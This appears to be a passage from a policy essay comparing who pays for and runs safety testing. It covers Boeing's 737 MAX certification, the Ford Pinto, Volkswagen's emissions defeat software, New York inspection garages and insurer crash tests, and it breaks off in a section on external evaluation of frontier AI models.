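The Navy's programmes may also have been careful because of conditions that a reorganisation cannot create. During the Cold War the country depended on its submarines, so Congress had a strong reason to keep paying for them, and a reactor accident could have closed foreign ports to the nuclear fleet. NASA had to justify the shuttle's cost every year. An agency with a secure budget can more easily give an engineer the power to say no.

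## Airliners: approval by the maker's own engineers

Boeing pays some of its engineers to check parts of each new design against federal safety rules and to approve or reject them on behalf of the American government. About 1,500 people had this power while the company was developing the 737 MAX, a new version of its best-selling airliner. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

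### Who checks a new design

Before a manufacturer can sell a new airliner in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must issue a type certificate, which approves the design. The manufacturer pays for the analysis, laboratory tests and test flights and must show that the design meets the rules, and the FAA must then find that it does. The agency has too few engineers to examine everything, so for more than 50 years it has authorised qualified people at the manufacturers to do part of the work. Regulators in other countries also use this system, called delegated certification. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of an 18-month investigation.

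Between 2005 and 2009, the FAA stopped appointing each engineer individually and began authorising the company as a whole. Under the old system, the engineers dealt directly with an FAA official. Now Boeing picks its own authorised engineers, and they usually take their questions to Boeing managers, who decide what to pass on to the FAA. Boeing paid the engineers under both systems, so the change affected who chose them and whom they answered to. An engineer who had worked under both told the *Seattle Times* that people in the old system knew they would "lose our livelihood" if they did not decide as the FAA would. That is one person's recollection, but it fits the economists' reasoning about Gujarat's auditors, who had most to fear from the client who picked them.

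### One failure in a billion hours

Federal rules sort failures by how much harm they would do. A catastrophic failure, one that would probably destroy the aircraft, must not result from any single fault and must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA takes to mean no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets the limit, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than 340 years.

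Makers therefore test components separately and multiply their failure rates, as with Sandia's warheads. Two independent devices that each fail once in about 32,000 hours should both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Testing one device to the 32,000-hour standard takes about 95,000 hours, which 20 copies can complete in under seven months. But here too, one cause can make both devices fail. Birds fly in flocks, so one encounter can damage both engines, and an engine that explodes can damage the rest of the aircraft.

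The component tests also have gaps. To check that an engine can survive a bird strike, testers run it at full power and fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon. Engineers have argued for years about which birds to use, how many, and how fast.

### Why airliners are reliable anyway

The sociologist John Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that calculations built on such tests should not be accurate to one in a billion. Yet airliners have turned out about as reliable as the calculations predicted. Downer cites an estimate that a passenger who took one random flight every day would reach an even chance of dying in a crash after 19,000 years.

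Downer's explanation is that makers change the basic design of airliners slowly, and each type flies for millions of hours. The FAA can therefore look at the record of earlier models, check that the changes will not make the new one less reliable, and expect it to perform about as well. Investigators also study each accident for faults that the tests missed. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in flight in the 1950s, investigators found that stress had concentrated at the corners of openings in the cabin. Pressure tests had not revealed this, and makers adopted rounded windows.

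The armed forces also do some of the testing. Airliner makers wanted electronic flight controls and lightweight composite materials because both save fuel, but they waited until military aircraft had used them for decades. Air forces adopt new technology earlier because they accept more risk in return for better performance, so taxpayers fund what Downer calls an unofficial test programme for civil aviation.

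Concorde is the main counter-example. Its shape, materials and cruising height were all new to passenger aircraft, and only 14 entered service. It had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, a rate Downer considers at least ten times worse than that of ordinary airliners. One crash is weak evidence, because it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 9,000 flights to one in two million. Slayton and Spinardi, whom Downer cites, also dispute how cautious the industry is. They found that many aviation engineers regard the move to composites as a radical step.

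If Downer is mostly right, much of the safety of airliners comes from building nearly the same machine thousands of times and correcting it after each failure. In that case, the low accident rate does not show that certification tests are rigorous, whoever pays for them, and the regulator's most important decision is whether a change is small enough for the old safety record to apply. The 737 MAX was the twelfth variation on an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, and Boeing had strong commercial reasons to present the changes as small.

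### A flight control that grew stronger

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo. The MAX's larger engines, mounted in a different position, changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. Boeing corrected for this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed the nose pointing too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one.

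Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. Under a 2011 contract, it would have owed Southwest Airlines at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA had required that training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the total would have been between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to this kind of fault within four seconds. Boeing's safety assessment kept the assumption of a quick response and rated the failure as less than catastrophic. The rating mattered more than any component test, because the rules that no single fault may cause a failure, and that it must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours,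 apply only to catastrophic failures. Boeing's own engineers made the judgement about pilots' response on which the rating depended.

On 30 March 2016, after flight tests had shown poor handling near a stall, two senior managers approved a stronger version of MCAS that would also work at low speed. It could now move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated, up from 0.6. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing did not re-evaluate the system after this change or analyse the possible effects of one or more faults. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that at the time of the approval he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the simulator test had gone so badly.

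Some of Boeing's authorised engineers did see the danger. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Another raised the effects of false readings and repeated activation in June 2016, after MCAS had worked against a test pilot in flight. Colleagues decided there was "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments, and nobody told the FAA.

### What the regulator was told

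In June 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system. According to their notes, presenting it as a new function could lead to "a greater certification and training impact". One of the authorised engineers agreed with the decision. Boeing replied to the committee that the employees had decided at the meeting to keep using the name MCAS, but the notes show that the name was for internal use. The description was technically accurate, as the committee concedes, and Boeing did call MCAS new in some of the information it gave the FAA.

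Within hours of approving the stronger version of MCAS in 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to remove the system from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training agreed, without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing did not know about the redesign either. It had delegated approval of MCAS to Boeing, which did not update the certification plans.

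Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But on MCAS the report largely agrees with the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of technical staff from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators. The panel found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through separate groups. It believed that if the agency's technical staff had fully understood the system, they would probably have required a special review. That review would probably have found that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the control that pilots use to raise the nose.

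The panel also found that the FAA had first kept safety-critical work on MCAS for itself and later handed it to Boeing. Across the project, the FAA increased the certification tasks it delegated to Boeing from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016.

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air MAX triggered MCAS, and the crew recovered because a third pilot in the cockpit told them to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain's maintenance entry did not mention this. The next day the same aircraft took off from Jakarta with a different crew, who counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

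Pilots learned only after that crash that MCAS existed. An alert that should have appeared when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80 per cent of MAX aircraft. Boeing had known about the fault since August 2017, and an authorised engineer had agreed to leave the repair until 2020.

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime unless Boeing fixed the software. The FAA relied on new instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, after a false reading triggered MCAS four times. All 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

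An unfinished FAA review, dated a month before the second crash, concluded that Boeing's handling of MCAS had complied with the regulations. No rule required Boeing to share the ten-second test or much of the other information it had withheld. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, however, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of them, and a jury acquitted him.

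Shavell's explanation for careless firms, that they are too poor to care about accidents, does not fit Boeing. By January 2020 the company put the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion, about 50 times the most it could have owed Southwest. But Boeing was certain to owe Southwest money if it missed a target, while managers thought a crash extremely unlikely. Personal rewards also favoured speed. Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options after the first flight, in thanks for keeping to schedule. The company had looked for savings in testing early on, cutting 2,000 hours in 2012 from checks on whether changes to the aircraft's electronics had disturbed functions that already worked.

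### Pressure on the authorised engineers

Boeing surveyed its authorised engineers in November 2016, and a whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. More than 520 engineers responded, roughly a third of those surveyed. Of the respondents, 39 per cent said they had perceived undue pressure, and 80 per cent of that group had perceived it more than once. About 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Engineers attributed the pressure to heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of representing the FAA while also serving as Boeing's technical experts.

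Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, pointed out that 97 per cent of those surveyed understood the process for reporting pressure. His point does not address the 29 per cent who were afraid to use it. The survey may overstate how common pressure was, since people who had felt it may have been more likely to reply. It also does not show how many engineers gave in to pressure and approved something they thought unsafe.

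FAA employees also reported pressure. In a survey of the agency's safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56 per cent of respondents in the aircraft certification service said outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions, though only a quarter of those invited across the wider safety organisation replied. The committee also reports that FAA managers sided with Boeing and overruled the agency's own publicly paid specialists on the protection of the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the 787.

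### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation say the FAA could not do without it. The office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, six of them senior. To replace 1,500 authorised engineers, the FAA would have to recruit many people from the industry and teach them systems that Boeing's staff already knew. In principle, delegation also lets the FAA's few specialists concentrate on new or dangerous features. On the MAX, the FAA delegated approval of the most dangerous new feature to Boeing, so part of the problem was how the FAA chose what to delegate.

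The other defence of delegation is the safety record. The FAA said in August 2018 that deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights had fallen by 95 per cent in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018 only one passenger died in an accident on an American airline. Delegation was in use throughout, so it is at least compatible with very safe flying.

But the record covers both versions of delegation, and most airliners flying in those years were types that the FAA had approved before 2009. It is therefore weak evidence for letting companies choose and manage the authorised engineers. Boeing developed the 787 and the MAX under the newer system, and both were later grounded, the 787 after battery failures in 2013, though two cases are too few to conclude that the system is at fault.

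In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing the agency's engineers and inspectors warned against a plan to replace early checks with audits after approval. They wrote that it "contradicts human nature" to expect a company with large financial incentives to always reach the right findings. The unions had an interest in protecting FAA jobs, but their warning that later audits were unlikely to catch an unsafe design proved correct in the case of the MAX.

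### New rules and four missing bolts

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers still pay their authorised engineers, but the law gave the FAA more control over those engineers. The agency must approve each person a large manufacturer selects and assign them an FAA adviser, and it can fine managers who interfere with them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the review of a safety assessment.

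An expert panel set up under the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its authorised engineers had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still punish the engineers through pay and the order of lay-offs. NASA's technical authority, by contrast, has its own chain of command.

On 5 January 2024 a panel filling an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX soon after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, partly because the seats beside the hole were empty, but Downer writes in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that it was a very close call. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's Renton factory had removed four bolts to make a repair and never put them back. Nobody had recorded the panel's removal, so no inspector knew to check it.

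In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. It also faulted the FAA, whose inspections and audits had failed to make Boeing fix repeated problems with its records of removed parts.

In 2018 Ed Pierson, a manager at the same factory and a retired naval officer, had warned Boeing about it and urged the head of the 737 programme to halt production, as the military would have done. By Pierson's account, the head replied that "the military is not a profit-making organization". The committee found no evidence that production faults contributed to the MAX crashes.

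The FAA had already taken some powers back from Boeing. Each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, and the agency had stopped Boeing issuing them for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. After the panel blew out, it also limited production of the MAX to 38 a month. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's general authority to approve its own work, but for three years instead of the usual five.

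On 12 September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations around the time of the accident. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed an authorised engineer to approve a MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, although the engineer had found that it did not meet the standards. Later that month the agency let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again, in alternate weeks with FAA inspectors, and said it had done so after reviewing Boeing's recent production quality. Alternating lets the FAA roughly compare whether its own inspectors find more faults than Boeing's people do. In October the agency raised the production limit to 42 a month.

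### Learning from accidents and near misses

In Downer's account, airliner safety depends on finding out why things went wrong, but a maker or regulator that shares the blame may not want to look. The United States gives that task to the National Transportation Safety Board. Congress funds the board and in 1975 made it independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. The board cannot write rules or issue fines. It publishes the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations, which the FAA must answer but can reject.

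Boeing's engineers still help to examine the wreckage because few other people know the aircraft as well, but the board alone decides the cause. Courts may not use its conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to dispute them. In 2014 the board found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a 787 battery failure and that the FAA had failed to notice. After the MAX crashes it examined the assumption that pilots respond quickly and correctly amid several alarms.

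Near misses can reveal the same faults without killing anyone, but only if people report them. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain, and that airline had warned only its own pilots. The FAA then set up a national reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA has run the scheme, though the FAA pays for it. NASA holds the reports and removes names before sharing them, which protects pilots from the FAA. The FAA also normally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported them promptly.

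But a warning helps only if somebody acts on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Pilots had been reporting near collisions with military helicopters there for more than three decades, according to Schulman's *If the Reagan Airport Crash Was “Waiting to Happen”* (2025). The FAA, which controlled the helicopter routes, closed the one involved only after the collision.

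## Cars: makers' declarations, hired test houses and insurers' crash tests

An American carmaker can sell a new model without safety approval, once it declares that the model meets the federal standards. By contrast, Boeing needed a certificate from the FAA before it could sell the 737 MAX, even though its own engineers did most of the checking.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes those standards but does not certify vehicles or issue approval labels. Instead, it has tested a selection of vehicles itself since 1968. Most standards describe a test, such as a crash into a barrier at a set speed. NHTSA (2020) explains in a notice that these procedures apply to the agency's own checks. A maker may use other tests or computer models, as long as it takes reasonable care to ensure that the car complies. If the car does not comply, the maker must tell the agency and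 the owners, and fix the car.

In the European Union a maker needs approval from a national authority before it can sell a new model. The authority relies on tests by a technical service, which is a laboratory or inspection company that the authority has designated. The maker chooses and pays the technical service, much as Gujarat's factories once chose and paid their auditors. The maker can also choose the authority, because an approval from one member state is valid in all of them.

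The American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for US carmakers, calls the American system "trust-but verify" and the international approval system "verify-but-trust". It argues that American makers test well beyond the legal minimum because they bear the responsibility if NHTSA tests one of their cars and it fails. The strength of that incentive depends on how likely NHTSA is to test a car and how serious the consequences of failing are.

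Exhaust emissions are an exception to American self-certification. A maker must get a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling a model, but runs most of the tests for the application itself. Volkswagen's deception took place under this system of advance approval.

### The Pinto memo

The Ford Pinto, a small car launched in 1970, is the best-known case against trusting carmakers. Its fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. In the popular version of the story, Ford calculated that paying for burn deaths would be cheaper than an $11 repair, so it did not change the tank.

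In 1991 the law professor Gary Schwartz showed that much of the popular account of the Ford Pinto was wrong. Ford had sent the famous memo to NHTSA to argue against a proposed rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. The memo covered the 12.5 million cars and light trucks that all makers sold in a year, and did not estimate what Ford would pay in lawsuits. It compared a cost of $137 million with benefits of $49.5 million, using the regulator's value of $200,000 per life. The death toll was also far lower than people believed. According to WardsAuto, Schwartz counted 27 deaths in Pinto fires after rear-end collisions.

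Ford is still open to criticism despite this correction, because its own crash tests had shown before the launch that the tank could leak in rear impacts at modest speeds. Ford decided against inexpensive changes that would have helped. No federal standard covered rear impacts at the time, so Ford could truthfully declare that the Pinto complied. Under self-certification, it had no duty to act on bad results from tests that the law did not require. Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars in 1978, after an NHTSA investigation.

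### Software that recognised the test

In 2006 Volkswagen was developing a diesel engine for the American market, where limits on nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, were about to become much stricter. Volkswagen later admitted in a plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice that supervisors had realised they could not meet the limits with a car that enough people would buy, and had decided to cheat on the emissions tests instead.

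Regulators measure emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car run at speed while standing still. The driver follows a published schedule of speeds, and the steering wheel hardly moves. According to the EPA, quoted in Autocar's *VW emissions scandal*, Volkswagen's software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. If these matched the official test, the car ran its emission controls fully. Otherwise it switched to a road setting that reduced them.

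In May 2006 a Volkswagen engineer warned colleagues that a similar function borrowed from Audi existed purely to beat the test and could not be used in the American cars. That November other engineers took their concerns to the head of engine development, who told them to continue and, in substance, not to get caught.

The larger engines, which Audi developed, injected a urea solution into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. They injected less on the road, so the car could have a smaller tank, more luggage space and longer intervals between services. Buyers noticed these benefits but could not see the extra pollution.

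In 2012 parts of the exhaust system began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that some cars were staying in the test setting on the road, which strained parts that Volkswagen had not designed for it. They explained this to two supervisors, who both told them to destroy the document they had used. The engineers then added a check on the angle of the steering wheel to make the software better at recognising a test. Volkswagen installed the change in cars already on the road and told regulators and owners that the update was an improvement.

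### A road test for $69,387

The discovery began with an attempt to show that diesel cars could be clean. Measurements in Europe had found that diesel cars emitted much more nitrogen oxide on the road than in the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to show European lawmakers that cars built for the stricter American limits did better, and in November 2012 it asked for proposals to test some. A team at West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $193,662, with several options, and received about $69,387, according to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

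The team put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them in and around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco in the spring of 2013. It also had two of them, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, tested at the California Air Resources Board's laboratory. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these results for nitrogen oxides, against a limit of about 0.044 grams per kilometre:

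| Car | Official test in the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km, under 40 per cent of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on a hilly route |

The Passat also averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle. The team had checked its portable equipment against the laboratory's, so instrument error could not explain a gap this large. The hot engines should also have lowered emissions, which are normally highest after a cold start.

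Thompson and colleagues tested only three cars and warned against drawing conclusions about other models. They did not accuse anyone of cheating. The ICCT, which paid for the tests, had hoped the cars would be clean, so a wish to please it would have pushed the team towards the opposite of what it found.

Volkswagen learned of the findings in March 2014, and its supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. For more than a year the company blamed driving patterns and technical faults, and it carried out a recall that did not remove the cause. The researchers could not force Volkswagen to explain, but the California Air Resources Board could, because the company needed its approval to sell 2016 models in the state. The Board repeated the tests, asked increasingly specific questions and, with the EPA, threatened to withhold certificates. On 19 August 2015 a Volkswagen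 employee, ignoring supervisors' instructions, told the Board that the cars treated emissions differently on the rollers. The company admitted the deception two weeks later. By then, some employees had begun deleting documents, and about 40 people eventually deleted thousands.

EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars in the United States were affected and emitted up to 40 times the limit. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties.

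### Why the official tests missed it

Volkswagen ran its own certification tests, but an honest tester in its place would not have uncovered the deception, because the software responded to the test procedure and gave the same clean result to anyone who followed it. Makers also had to test cars they had already sold, and the EPA tested a few dozen models a year itself, but neither check uncovered the deception. Backchecks like Gujarat's would not have helped either, because Volkswagen's numbers were real measurements of a car that behaved differently on the rollers than on the road.

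Regulators knew that makers could fit devices that defeat emission controls. The EPA had sued Volkswagen over such devices on its 1973 models, and the company settled for $120,000, as Carder and colleagues point out. In September 2015, a week after accusing Volkswagen of using defeat devices, the EPA told all makers that it would add screening for them to its checks. Makers can plan for a test with a published schedule of speeds, so the screening has to use tests they have not seen.

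European diesels also polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, often without hidden software. ICCT (2014) collected measurements on 15 diesel cars, most of them European, over 97 trips, and found that their emissions averaged about seven times the latest European limit. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments road-tested almost 150 models. About 90 per cent exceeded the limit, according to an article from the University of Michigan. Many makers argued openly that the law let them reduce emission controls to protect the engine. The European Court of Justice rejected a broad reading of that exemption in December 2020.

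### What Europe changed

Before the reform, the European approval system checked little after a car went on sale. When the European Commission (2016) proposed the reform, it cited a consultation in which only 2.9 per cent of respondents thought the existing checks on the market were effective. The Commission also wanted makers to stop paying technical services directly and instead pay national authorities, which would then pay the testers. Governments and the Parliament left that change out of the final law.

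The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), which took effect in September 2020, relies on supervision instead. National authorities must continuously monitor the technical services they designate. Each country must check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered the year before. The Commission can test cars at its own expense, order recalls across the Union and fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle. Europe added repeat measurements but still let makers choose and pay their testers, the reverse of Gujarat's permanent reform.

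It is not yet clear whether the reform has made technical services stricter. The European Commission's *Vehicle Safety Market Surveillance Yearly Report* covers the Commission's own checks from February 2019 to the end of 2021, so the Commission is using its new power, but there are no similar checks from before the reform to compare them with. Newer diesels emit much less on the road, probably mainly because of a separate rule that did not change who pays the tester. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass a test on public roads with portable equipment like that used in California.

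### Garages that compete for customers

Competition may encourage carmakers to cheat. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition to more cheating. The researchers modelled road emissions alongside market shares and the number of similar cars on sale. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred cheating from emissions. Garages that inspect cars already in use provide a more detailed test of the same idea.

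New York requires regular emissions tests and licenses private garages to do them. Car owners choose and pay the garage, which also hopes to win their repair work. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. A typical car could bring in more than $2,000 a year in service and repairs, while the state fixed the inspection fee at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. The Gujarat reform also included a fixed fee, but in New York garages still competed on leniency because owners could go elsewhere.

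Each additional garage within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher, after adjusting for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, and the researchers calculated that each extra competitor leads garages to pass about one in every 100 cars that should fail. The first competitor had the largest effect, and pass rates kept rising until there were about six.

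Neighbourhoods with many garages might simply have better-maintained cars, so the researchers looked for signs of manipulation:

- At 442 garages that only inspected their owner's fleet, such as those of city governments and utilities, pass rates did not rise with the number of neighbours. These garages had no customers to lose.
- A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer just before the test. The rules made this easier for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 than for newer ones. Each extra competitor raised pass rates by 0.25 percentage points for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones.
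- Garages in their first year, which had few regular customers, responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones.
- Owners of luxury cars are less likely to shop around for another garage, and competition had no clear effect on their pass rates.

The second result is hard to explain without cheating, since newer cars in the same neighbourhoods did not benefit. Competition between neighbouring garages is only part of the problem, because a garage with no rival nearby still wants the owner's repair work. Earlier studies of older exhaust tests in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20 to 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, some undercover, and revoked or suspended 175 licences, so even regular checks had not removed the incentive to cheat.

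### Crash tests paid for by insurers

Insurers have the opposite interest, because they pay for medical treatment and repairs after a crash. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit that has rated cars in frontal crash tests since 1995. Like a carmaker that certifies its own cars, the institute pays for, runs and judges its own tests, but it gains nothing when a particular car does well. It cannot stop a car from being sold, so its influence depends on buyers reading the ratings and makers wanting good ones. Reactor insurers used safety grades similarly, but they could directly charge a careless owner more.

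By 2012 most cars did well in the institute's main frontal test, in which 40 per cent of the car's width hits a barrier, but more than 10,000 people a year were dying in frontal crashes. The institute investigated crashes that had killed or seriously injured people in well-rated cars, and found that many of the cars had hit another vehicle or a tree with only the front corner. Such an impact misses the car's main crash-absorbing structure, so the force goes into the wheel and the area around the driver's feet.

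The institute introduced a small-overlap test to reproduce this. A car hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour, striking it with 25 per cent of its front on the driver's side. The first results, for 11 luxury and near-luxury models, appeared in August 2012. Three earned one of the top two ratings, according to Claims Journal (2012). Four were "marginal" and four, including the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and the Audi A4, were "poor". The institute's president, Adrian Lund, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Many cars flunk new type of crash test* that nearly every new car did well in the institute's and the government's other frontal tests.

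Volvo's S60 earned the top rating. Volvo dealers who shared their figures sold 41 per cent more S60s in the week after the announcement than in the week before, but one week's sales at a limited number of dealers are weak evidence of a lasting effect. Makers responded by strengthening their cars. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* reports that 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 models, and that nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating.

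The changes seem to have saved lives. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, compared drivers in real frontal crashes, adjusting for driver age and sex, vehicle type and weight, and the number of vehicles involved. Drivers of cars rated good were 12 per cent less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11 per cent for cars rated acceptable and 5 per cent for those rated marginal, though the last figure could be due to chance. The difference was much larger for the institute's separate side-impact test, where drivers of cars rated good were 70 per cent less likely to die in driver's-side crashes than drivers of cars rated poor.

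The institute's own staff did the study, and cars with good ratings may be safer in ways the test does not measure. The same caution applies to IIHS's claim that five of its crash tests have saved nearly 50,000 lives, since makers might have made some of the improvements anyway. Even so, road deaths are a better check on a test than its own scores, and few of the other fields have such a check.

### Designing to the test

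Critics object that a published crash test encourages makers to strengthen only what the test measures. The institute found evidence of this in its own programme. It had tested only the driver's side, because every car has a driver but not always a passenger. When it ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles with good ratings for the driver, only one earned a good rating. Some makers had reinforced the driver's side more than the passenger's.

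The institute replied that it had encouraged makers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models sooner, and that it expected them to protect both sides eventually. It began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its highest award. Its main defence is that death rates show designing for the test also helped drivers in real crashes.

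A maker that designs for a crash test still has to build a stronger car, because steel behaves the same way in a laboratory as on a road. Volkswagen's software, by contrast, could switch off the emission controls as soon as the test ended. The insurers' institute could correct narrow designs by adding another published test, but regulators had to measure Volkswagen's cars in conditions the software did not recognise.

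## Frontier AI models: who pays for the testing now

The company that builds a frontier AI model usually pays for its safety tests, runs them and decides whether the results are good enough. American carmakers do the same, but they must meet federal standards, while AI developers mostly write their own. Governments, non-profit groups and consultancies also test the models, though usually only when a developer gives them access.

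### Rules that developers write for themselves

Testing normally has two stages, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers. A company's internal team first checks whether a model could do something dangerous, and then whether the safeguards against it work. Outside assessors can, "where appropriate", confirm the findings or supply expertise the company lacks, which leaves the company to decide when to use them.

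Each company judges the results against its own safety framework, a published policy on which dangers it will test for and how it will respond. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of these policies and found that independent oversight was largely absent. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic, with 75 per cent, described such a post in detail. Several companies measured a model's risk relative to competitors' models, so if one firm lowered its standard, the others could have a reason to lower theirs. The scores are based on the published policies, so they may miss internal checks that a company has not described.

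A company's leaders may be able to overrule its safety body. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, also praised OpenAI's outside testing and its comparatively broad assessment of risk. A group that leaders can override has less power than the technical authority that the Columbia board wanted at NASA.

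### Public testing without a public veto

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, test models at taxpayers' expense. They can test unreleased models only if the developers agree. Unlike the FDA, which can refuse to approve a drug, they cannot block a model's release.

The early budgets of the British and American government AI institutes were a small fraction of what the FDA spends on reviewing drugs. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its institute. Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for the American institute, then called the AI Safety Institute.

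Public bodies also fund private evaluators. The UK institute helps fund METR, a non-profit evaluator, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical help in assessing whether people could lose control of AI systems. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a digest of AI policy research.

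### Cash, credits and access

Private evaluators have different rules about accepting money from the companies they test. METR and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) refuse it. AVERI is a non-profit that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that studies the progress of AI, accepts it (Epoch AI, *Our funding*). Other firms sell evaluation as a service, including the defence contractor Booz Allen (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

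| Evaluator | Cash from AI companies | Help in kind | Main income |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses it, and also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies | Accepts free use of models | Donations from foundations and individuals; the UK institute; a contract with the European AI Office |
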